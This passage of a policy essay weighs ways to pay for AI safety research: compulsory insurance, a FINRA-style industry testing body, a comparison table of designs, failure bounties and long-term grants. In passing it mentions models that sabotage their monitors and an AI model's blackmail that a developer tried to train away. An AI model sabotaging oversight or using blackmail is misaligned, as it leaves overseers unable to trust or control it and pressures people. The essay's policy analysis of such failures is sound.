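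Compulsory insurance would spread the cost and give insurers a financial reason to inspect developers. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have been asking regulators to let them exclude AI risks, and suggest that governments require explicit cover when they buy AI. However, an insurer with few past claims to go on may only ask for a checklist, and a developer can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Lawmakers could also weaken liability by accident. If proof of compliance protected a company in court, the company would lose its reason to look for dangers the rules don't cover.

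### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to test advanced models, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that most American stockbrokers must join. It writes rules, inspects its members and fines them, under the supervision of a federal agency. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body for AI by September.

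An industry-run regulator for AI could pay well enough to hire good evaluators, replace an outdated test within weeks and charge its members for shared research. INPO did some of this for nuclear power. But such a regulator can also be too lax with its members, as FINRA's predecessor was. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many large technology stocks hardly ever quoted prices ending in an odd eighth of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. In 1996 the federal Securities and Exchange Commission censured the regulator for failing to police these dealers, and the regulator agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

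In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to make sure none of them got ahead. The companies settled without admitting it. If AI developers pool their safety research, each may likewise feel no pressure to do more than the others. They could also choose tests that their own models pass and smaller rivals can't afford.

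Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could end up "as a checkbox exercise" unless companies had to fix what testers found. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would require outside evaluators.

### Rewarding progress that nobody can measure

| Design | Needs a measurable target? | New money, or existing money redirected? | Can it recognise an unexpected solution? |
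|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-forcing rule | Yes, years ahead | Redirected, though suppliers may invest too | Yes, if it meets the target |
| Required plan | No, but results help | Redirected | Only if the company does |
| Safety case | No | Redirected | Yes, with an expert regulator |
| Outside evaluators | No | New if outsiders pay, but the people are scarce | Yes, if they choose their own methods |
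| Expiring or secret tests | Yes, one at a time | Redirected, unless someone funds new tests | Only when the test changes |
| Levy or public grants | No | New | Yes, if reviewers are open to it |
| Required research share | Only of spending | Redirected | Only if the company does |
| Prize or purchase commitment | Yes | New | Yes, if it meets the terms |
| Liability and insurance | No, but courts must measure the harm | Redirected | Yes, if it prevents accidents |
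| Industry standards body | For its tests | New to research if members pay extra | Depends on its staff |

Designs that pay for results need a way to check them, and the others rely on somebody's judgement. No such check exists for the hardest problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and this is true even for subjects much easier to evaluate than a model's aims.

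Nobody can yet demonstrate that a highly capable model has the aims its developers intended. Regulators can partly get around this by rewarding people who prove a safety claim false, because anyone can check a transcript in which a model sabotages its monitor. A government could pay a large bounty for each such failure and require the developer to respond to it. Developers would then have a reason to abandon weak methods. But they might also patch each failure separately, as Anthropic did when it first tried to train away blackmail, so the government would have to keep paying for new kinds of failure. The bounty would still do little for a researcher whose idea needs five years of work before there is anything to test.

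For that researcher, the most relevant evidence concerns grant design. In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two groups of similarly accomplished American biologists. One group had ordinary government grants, with short review cycles and results promised in advance. The other was funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation that chooses people instead of projects, funds them for at least five years and tolerates early failure. The foundation's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and explored newer subjects, but they also had more flops.

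The foundation chose people who had already done excellent work, and the comparison may not have fully adjusted for that advantage. Biologists can also eventually repeat one another's experiments and find out who was right. In AI safety, a panel might spend years funding a school of thought whose members are confident but mistaken. But a panel can support several schools at once, which a rule requiring a single test can't do, and a levy would pay for their research without taking anyone away from compliance work that is due.
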